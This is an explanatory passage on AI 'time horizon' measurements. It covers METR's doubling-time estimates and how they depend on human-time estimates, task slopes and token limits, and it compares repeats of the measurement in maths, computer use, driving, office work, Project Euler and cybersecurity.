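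Those two figures are consistent, since a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach 40 hours in October 2026. In January, Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year, so progress has been near the top of the range that a well-informed forecaster expected. There is no sign yet of the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted.

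But a fall from 4.3 months (131 days) to 3.6 months is not good evidence that progress has sped up. The fall is 16%, and changing the suite in January had reduced the doubling time by 21% for largely the same models. Separating the effect of faster progress from the effect of changing the tasks would require knowing the trend up to early 2026 on the new tasks alone. Models from before 2025 can't help, because they would fail nearly all tasks that take a week.

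According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Random errors in them would largely cancel, but METR's estimators could share a tendency to guess too high or too low, especially on projects that nobody has done under timed conditions. Suppose the best horizon had reached 40 hours by the day of the report, 361 days after Opus 4.5 came out. The first column shows the longest doubling time consistent with that, and the other two show how it changes if METR has misjudged the human times for the long tasks by a factor of two.

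| Line to a 40-hour horizon from | Times correct | True times half as long | True times twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 143 days | 160 days | 129 days |
| Opus 4.5 | 124 days | 189 days | 92 days |

A twofold error changes the doubling time since GPT-4 by little more than a tenth, but over the last year alone it is the difference between a doubling time of three months and one of six. The table doesn't adjust Opus 4.5's horizon, though some of the long tasks used to measure it also have estimated times. If METR's estimates were off by the same factor on both suites, part of the error would cancel.

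Difficulty may also rise at a different rate among very long tasks. Suppose each doubling of human time adds half as much difficulty for AI above 16 hours as it does below. If models improved at a steady pace, their horizons would then double every 3.6 months up to 16 hours and every 1.8 months after that. Difficulty could rise more slowly in this way if the second half of a week-long project mostly requires more of the same work as the first. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, particularly when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to time-horizon diagnostics.

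### Work that needs judgement

METR also gave models tasks whose results a program can't check, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

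However, the models are improving at the design task. METR rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless METR has a higher standard for designs it would use than for designs that clear the bar.

These results can't go on the time horizon chart. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so a model that completes week-long programming tasks but does worse than people at scoring arguments is failing for reasons unrelated to length. Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" can show that models got better, but not how many times better, so they don't give a doubling time. METR also has few such tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends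 on them to remain hard to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models do worse on open-ended work. Two days before METR's report, OpenAI had said that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at a factor of 33 for 80% horizons, though the larger horizon is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR.

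### Measuring difficulty by more than human time

If human time predicts success less well on long and open-ended tasks, evaluators could record several features of each task and estimate how much each affects success. METR's messiness score was an early attempt at this. In the original data, one extra point of messiness lowered success about as much as doubling the task's length. Suppose that still held, and an agent had a 40-hour horizon on tasks with about three points, the suite's average. On tasks with nine points, the low end of the estimate for writing a good research paper, its horizon would halve six times, to less than 40 minutes.

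That calculation goes beyond the data, but it shows how one agent could complete a week of programming and still fail at a much shorter piece of research. With several features, an evaluator would report a separate horizon for each kind of work. Each horizon would need enough tasks of its own, so the shortage of long tasks would get worse.

Cost is another candidate, in particular the combined cost of the people and the AI needed to finish a job:

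cost = hourly wage × hours of human work + price of the AI used

Suppose two projects would each take a person 200 hours without AI. With AI, the first takes 20 hours of human work at $100 an hour and $3,000 of AI use, for a total of $5,000. The second takes 150 hours and $500 of AI use, for a total of $15,500. The two are equally hard when measured by human time without AI, but the second has a higher combined cost because it still needs a person for most of the work. An agent working alone is therefore more likely to fail at the second.

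Cost data would also be easier to collect than human completion times. Few engineers now write software without AI, so the time an unaided person needs for a month-long project is increasingly a guess. Companies already know what they pay their staff and spend on AI, and they could supply figures for real projects that nobody would pay a baseliner to repeat.

But the combined cost of a task falls as AI improves, which would distort the doubling time. Suppose an agent's horizon in unaided human time doubles every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, while the combined cost of any given task halves. If evaluators measured the horizon by what tasks cost at the time of each test, it would grow only fourfold, doubling every six months. They could avoid this by fixing each task's cost at one date, but the scale would still depend on what AI could do then, because tasks that suited that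 AI would be cheap and so count as easy. Compared with a scale of human time, this would understate the horizons of models with strengths similar to that AI's and overstate those of models with different strengths.

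## Repeating the measurement on other kinds of task

METR's task suites consist mostly of software work, so the doubling time it measured may not apply to other kinds of work. METR and several other groups have therefore repeated the measurement on maths problems, computer use, driving, cybersecurity and office work. Horizons differ by as much as a hundredfold between these fields. Most of the doubling times are between two and six months. They are not fully comparable, because each depends on how steeply success falls with task length and on where the human completion times came from.

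### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reused other people's results from nine existing benchmarks. METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. For each benchmark, it fitted a trend to the models that had set a record.

On science questions, maths contests and competitive programming, the best models had horizons of between 50 and more than 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. On METR's own suite, which was in the middle of this group, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months. Over two years, a horizon grows 16-fold if it doubles every six months and about 4,000-fold if it doubles every two.

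Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, but they grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Poor perception may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. But poor perception doesn't explain why models did about as badly on WebArena, where they receive the structure of a web page as text. Physical tasks can be harder still. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

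Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on a one-hour task. If the software fails at a constant rate, its 50% horizon is the average time between takeovers multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.69. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the trend for the best self-driving cars may be different.

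METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

### Rough human times

For many of these benchmarks, METR had no timed human attempts, so it made rough estimates. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Kwa attempted 28 questions, got 24 right and used those times. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, Kwa assumed eight minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, based on memories of practising for job interviews. The times for OSWorld are the lengths of demonstrations.

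The AIME, a US maths exam with 15 questions in three hours, shows how much such choices can matter. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes compared with five. It then divided each question's time by the chance that a strong contestant would solve it, from 98% for the first question to 10% for the last. The result is the total time people would spend, on average, if they tried the question one after another until somebody solved it. This adjustment raises the last question from 24 minutes to about four hours.

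This adjustment is reasonable, but it widens the exam's range of human times from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. METR measured a doubling time of about three months on its mock AIME, but without the adjustment the same progress would give roughly seven months. METR doesn't adjust the times in its own suite this way, so the results for maths and software use different definitions of human time.

Kwa and colleagues had found a similar problem on SWE-bench Verified. Horizons there grew exponentially from late 2023 through 2024 but doubled about twice as fast as on METR's own tasks, probably because the estimated human times were much too short for the easiest problems. If the source of the human times can halve the doubling time within software, it could also explain much of the variation across fields, where doubling times range from two to six months.

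### When only an overall score is public

METR fits its usual curve to an agent's results on individual tasks, but most developers publish only one percentage for a whole benchmark. Many benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so METR added a term for lucky guesses:

success = c + (1 − c)·σ(β·log₂(h/t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 25% with four options and zero when no options are given. As before, h is the agent's 50% horizon, t is the human time and β is the slope. On tasks as long as its horizon, an agent would score 62.5% on a test with four options, because it would know half of the answers and guess a quarter of the rest correctly.

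A single score can't determine both h and β. METR therefore set β to 0.6, roughly its average on the original software suite, and searched for the value of h at which the predicted average score matched the real one.

The result then depends on a slope that METR measured in a different field. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people two minutes, guessing doesn't help, and the best agent's score rises from 20% to 50% in a year. The horizon at the end is two minutes whatever the slope, but the horizon at the start and the doubling time both depend on it:

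| Slope per doubling of length | Horizon at 20% | Horizon at 50% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 24 seconds | 2 minutes | 5.2 months |
| 1.2 | 54 seconds | 2 minutes | 10.4 months |

If the true slope is twice the assumed one, METR's doubling time is half as long as it should be. A real benchmark has tasks of different lengths, which complicates the arithmetic, but the estimated doubling time still depends on the assumed slope.

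METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had more detailed results. On its own suite, the horizons were always within a factor of two of the original ones and usually within 25%, as expected, since the slope came from that suite. On LiveCodeBench, the shortcut made growth look too fast because success falls much more steeply with task length than it does on METR's suite. METR had assumed that hard LiveCodeBench problems take people five times as long as easy ones, which, if correct, implies a slope of about 1.4. For the slope to match the one on METR's suite, the hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long.

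The shortcut also gave faster growth on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions. METR attributes this to the best models having shallower slopes, but in the example above, a shallower slope makes the shortcut understate growth. The two estimates also used scores from different sources, which may instead explain the difference.

The shortcut matters most for computer use, where METR had only overall scores for OSWorld. The finding that computer-use horizons grow about as fast as software horizons therefore assumes that task length affects success equally in both. METR considers the result very uncertain.

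### Where length hardly predicts success

When METR could estimate the slopes, it excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. An agent that passes 50% of one-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 77 seconds.

Questions about videos failed this test. METR used the length of the video as the human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR does not treat this as a 16-hour horizon. A person can skip through a long video, and answering a question about it usually takes no more steps than for a short one.

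METR also considered whether irrelevant footage was hiding a real relationship. CG-Bench, another benchmark, records how much of each video someone needs to watch to answer the question. METR ran GPT-4o mini on its 3,000 questions and found that success fell by 0.9 percentage points each time the length of the relevant footage doubled, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The length of the relevant footage therefore hardly predicts success either.

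The failure of SWE-Lancer is more surprising. OpenAI built this benchmark from about 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth more than $1 million in total. Better-paid jobs should generally take longer, but price had no significant relationship with o1's success. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the reason was still unclear. Price may be a poor measure of working time, or working time may be a poor predictor of success on these jobs. Finding out would require timing engineers on them. METR recommends reporting the share of the money a model earns instead of calculating a horizon in dollars.

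GPQA Diamond passed the test overall, but not for the strongest models. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that took experts longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on short and long ones. METR left out models whose slopes were below 0.25.

### Does leaving these benchmarks out favour a common trend?

METR excluded the benchmarks that fit its method worst, which makes the remaining ones look more alike. But the exclusions probably didn't hide any slow trends. When success barely depends on task length, a small rise in scores produces an enormous rise in the time horizon, so if METR had kept such benchmarks, most would have shown extremely short or erratic doubling times.

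Because of this exclusion, the study shows only that horizons grow exponentially on benchmarks where longer tasks are harder for AI, mostly doubling every two to six months. It can't show that AI improves at a similar rate on work where length has little effect on difficulty, since a doubling time means little there.

METR also couldn't apply the rule evenly. It assumes a slope of 0.6 for any benchmark with only an overall score, so only benchmarks with results for each task can fail. OSWorld might have failed if its developers had published those results.

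The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than the exclusions. METR notes that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, and that benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models for them. The nine benchmarks test hardly any of the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US.

### Text-based work from across the economy

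*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) studied a much broader range of work. It started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic assignments for each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information.

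The researchers gave the assignments to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. An answer counted as a success if it scored 7 or more, meaning a manager could use it without edits. The raters also estimated how long each assignment would take a person. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 assignments and 60,845 ratings.

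Models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. The success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. In the units used here, the slope is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's cut-off. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero.

They call this pattern a rising tide, in which models improve on short and long tasks together. METR's steeper curves would instead produce crashing waves, in which models quickly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them. The curves for models from 2025 were higher than those for earlier models but had almost the same slope, which is consistent with a rising tide.

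The horizon in this study doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 4.3 months for software since 2023. But this doesn't mean that models improved faster at office work. If the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length rise by δ each month, then

doubling time = β/δ

A short doubling time can therefore come from fast progress (a large δ) or from a flat curve (a small β). The table gives δ, calculated from the two doubling times using METR's typical slope of 0.6.

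| | Slope (β) | Monthly rise in log-odds (δ) | Doubling time | Success after a year on tasks now at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-based work | 0.08 | 0.03 | 2.7 months | 59% |
| METR's software tasks | 0.6 | 0.14 | 4.3 months | 84% |

By this measure, models improved more than four times as fast on METR's tasks, even though the doubling time there is longer. If text-based work had a slope of 0.6, the same gains in success would give a doubling time of about 20 months.

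The horizons also become hard to interpret. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to about 70%. A doubling time of 2.7 months implies that the length of task they complete 60% of the time grew from 1.5 hours to about 70 hours over those 15 months. Their 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues warn about this and prefer to report changes in success rates.

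The two measures give opposite results under a stricter standard that counts only answers of superior quality. The doubling time falls to 1.6 months, which suggests faster progress, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years under the normal standard.

The doubling time also changed a lot as more data came in. The first version of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, with about 17,000 ratings, gave 3.8 months. The annual gain in success rate barely changed, at 8–11 percentage points in the first version and 7.9–10 in the second.

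### Why the curve might be so flat

Inaccurate estimates of human time would flatten the curve, because they mix up short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider errors that large implausible. When METR checked its own estimates against later timings, 80% were within a factor of four, which implies a typical error of about a factor of two. The raters may have been less accurate than METR's staff, especially as nearly all of them estimated the time after reading the AI answers, but inaccurate estimates seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

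The difference between software and other work doesn't explain much either, since the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only 0.09 per doubling. METR's use of tasks that take a few seconds also explains little, because METR's data still gave a steep slope when Mertens and colleagues left out the shortest tasks.

Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks may matter more. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, whereas many of theirs have a range of acceptable ones. The format probably matters too. An agent on a long METR task has to write code, run it and fix what goes wrong, and one mistake can spoil the result. In this study, a model writes at most 700 words whether the task would take a person 20 minutes or a week. A person might spend most of that week collecting information that the assignment gives the model. Mertens and colleagues argue that if the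 word limit hurt long tasks most, it would have made the curve steeper. That is true of the limit itself, but supplying all the information removes much of what makes long tasks difficult.

The study is therefore good evidence that human time predicts AI success poorly on short written assignments from many occupations. It is weaker evidence about whole projects in those occupations, which involve files, software and other people. Nguyen and Fithian treat the study, along with the video benchmarks, as a case where human time is a poor predictor. They point out that a single scale of difficulty can still be useful when human time doesn't predict difficulty, and that another property of the tasks may predict it better in fields such as robotics.

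### Project Euler and answers without written reasoning

Project Euler is a website with mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The site records how long each user takes to submit the right answer after a problem is published, which gives researchers human times without paying anyone. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) used 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026, and took the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time.

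GPT-5.4 had the longest horizon, at 4.3 hours, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.4 hours and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.6 hours. Task length predicts success well here. Judging by the gaps between these models' 50% and 80% horizons, success rates fall with task length at least as steeply as on METR's suite. The constant-failure-rate curve that Ord proposed and later withdrew also fits most of the models fairly well.

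The record horizon rose 47-fold in 345 days. A line through the seven record-setting models gives a doubling time of about 75 days, close to METR's figure of 89 days for software since 2024. But Holmes and Schmitt describe their trend as a summary of the data rather than a stable law. Only three or four of the 50 problems took people longer than the best models' horizons, and the 90% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

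Using the five fastest solvers' times shortens all the horizons, because these solvers are much quicker than most skilled people. A bias that grows with difficulty would affect the doubling time more. The clock starts when a problem appears, so the recorded times include late starts and breaks. Someone who starts late or takes a break would rarely be among the first five to solve an easy problem, but might be among the first five to solve a hard one. The times for hard problems would then be too long, which would make the doubling time too short.

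Holmes and Schmitt left agents with elaborate scaffolds out of the trend. One of these scaffolds raised GPT-5's horizon from 0.56 to 1.44 hours, and another raised Grok 4 Fast's from 0.32 to 1.73 hours. The second increase equals about six months of progress at the measured pace. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the number of attempts also varied, but it shows how much the trend could change if newer models had better scaffolds than older ones.

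Progress seems to be much slower when models can't reason in writing before they answer. *Think Fast* (2026) found that time horizons under this condition double about once a year, with doubling times from 246 to 387 days depending on the category. This suggests that much of the faster growth elsewhere comes from better use of written reasoning, though differences between the tasks could also contribute.

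### Cybersecurity

Outside METR's suite, which itself includes some cybersecurity tasks, more groups have measured time horizons in cybersecurity than in any other field. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) combined five benchmarks whose tasks would take experts between half a second and 25 hours. Peters found that horizons had doubled about every five months and that the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take experts six minutes. Peters called this a rough research note, and the human times were estimates. In a November 2025 follow-up, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters asked for a security professional to help with such estimates.

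Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, later ran a study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

The two studies agree fairly well on the recent doubling time but not on the horizons. A horizon of six minutes in July 2025 that doubled every five months would reach about 16 minutes in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Lyptus's figure is about eleven times as long. Different tasks and human times can therefore change the horizons by a factor of ten while leaving the doubling time nearly the same.

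The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small test system. Experts made timed attempts at more than a third of the tasks, and AISI used experts' time estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period.

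AISI made that estimate in February 2026. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Leaving out any single model gives a February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual model. But two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

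Its tasks had also become too easy. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. AISI can still calculate horizons only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to estimate a horizon.

That limit makes models from different years easier to compare, but it probably also makes progress look slower. AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so a fixed limit lowers their horizons more. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the example of a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, 12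 times the limit. In the Lyptus study, a larger budget raised the best horizon from about three hours to 10.5 hours, a gain that would take about ten months at the pace since 2024.

### The results side by side

The table gives 50% horizons unless it states another success rate.

| Kind of task | Source of human times | Latest horizon | Doubling time | Period | Does length predict success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
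| Software, METR's TH1.1 | Timed experts, with estimates for 29% of tasks | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months | 2023 to 2025 | Yes, except between 2 and 30 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for engineers who know the code | 51 minutes (o1) | 2.3 months | Late 2023 to 2024 | Yes, but times for easy tasks are too short |
| Maths, science and programming questions | Expert times, exam rules and Kwa's own times | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | To mid-2025 | Mostly, but weakly for the best models on GPQA |
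| Computer use | Demonstrations and recorded attempts | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software | Similar to software | To early 2025 | Assumed for OSWorld |
| Tesla's driving software | Distance and assumed speed | No figure in METR's text | About 20 months | To mid-2025 | Assumed (constant failure rate) |
| Questions about videos | Length of the video | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | To mid-2025 | Hardly |
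| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer) | Price of the job | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | 2025 | Price doesn't |
| Text-based work | Workers' estimates | About 70 hours at 60% success | 2.7 months | Spring 2024 to summer 2025 | Weakly |
| Project Euler | Five fastest solvers | 4.3 hours (GPT-5.4) | 2.5 months | March 2025 to March 2026 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity (Lyptus and AISI) | Timed experts and estimates | About 3 hours with 2 million tokens | 4.7 to 5.7 months | 2024 to early 2026 | Inexactly, according to AISI |
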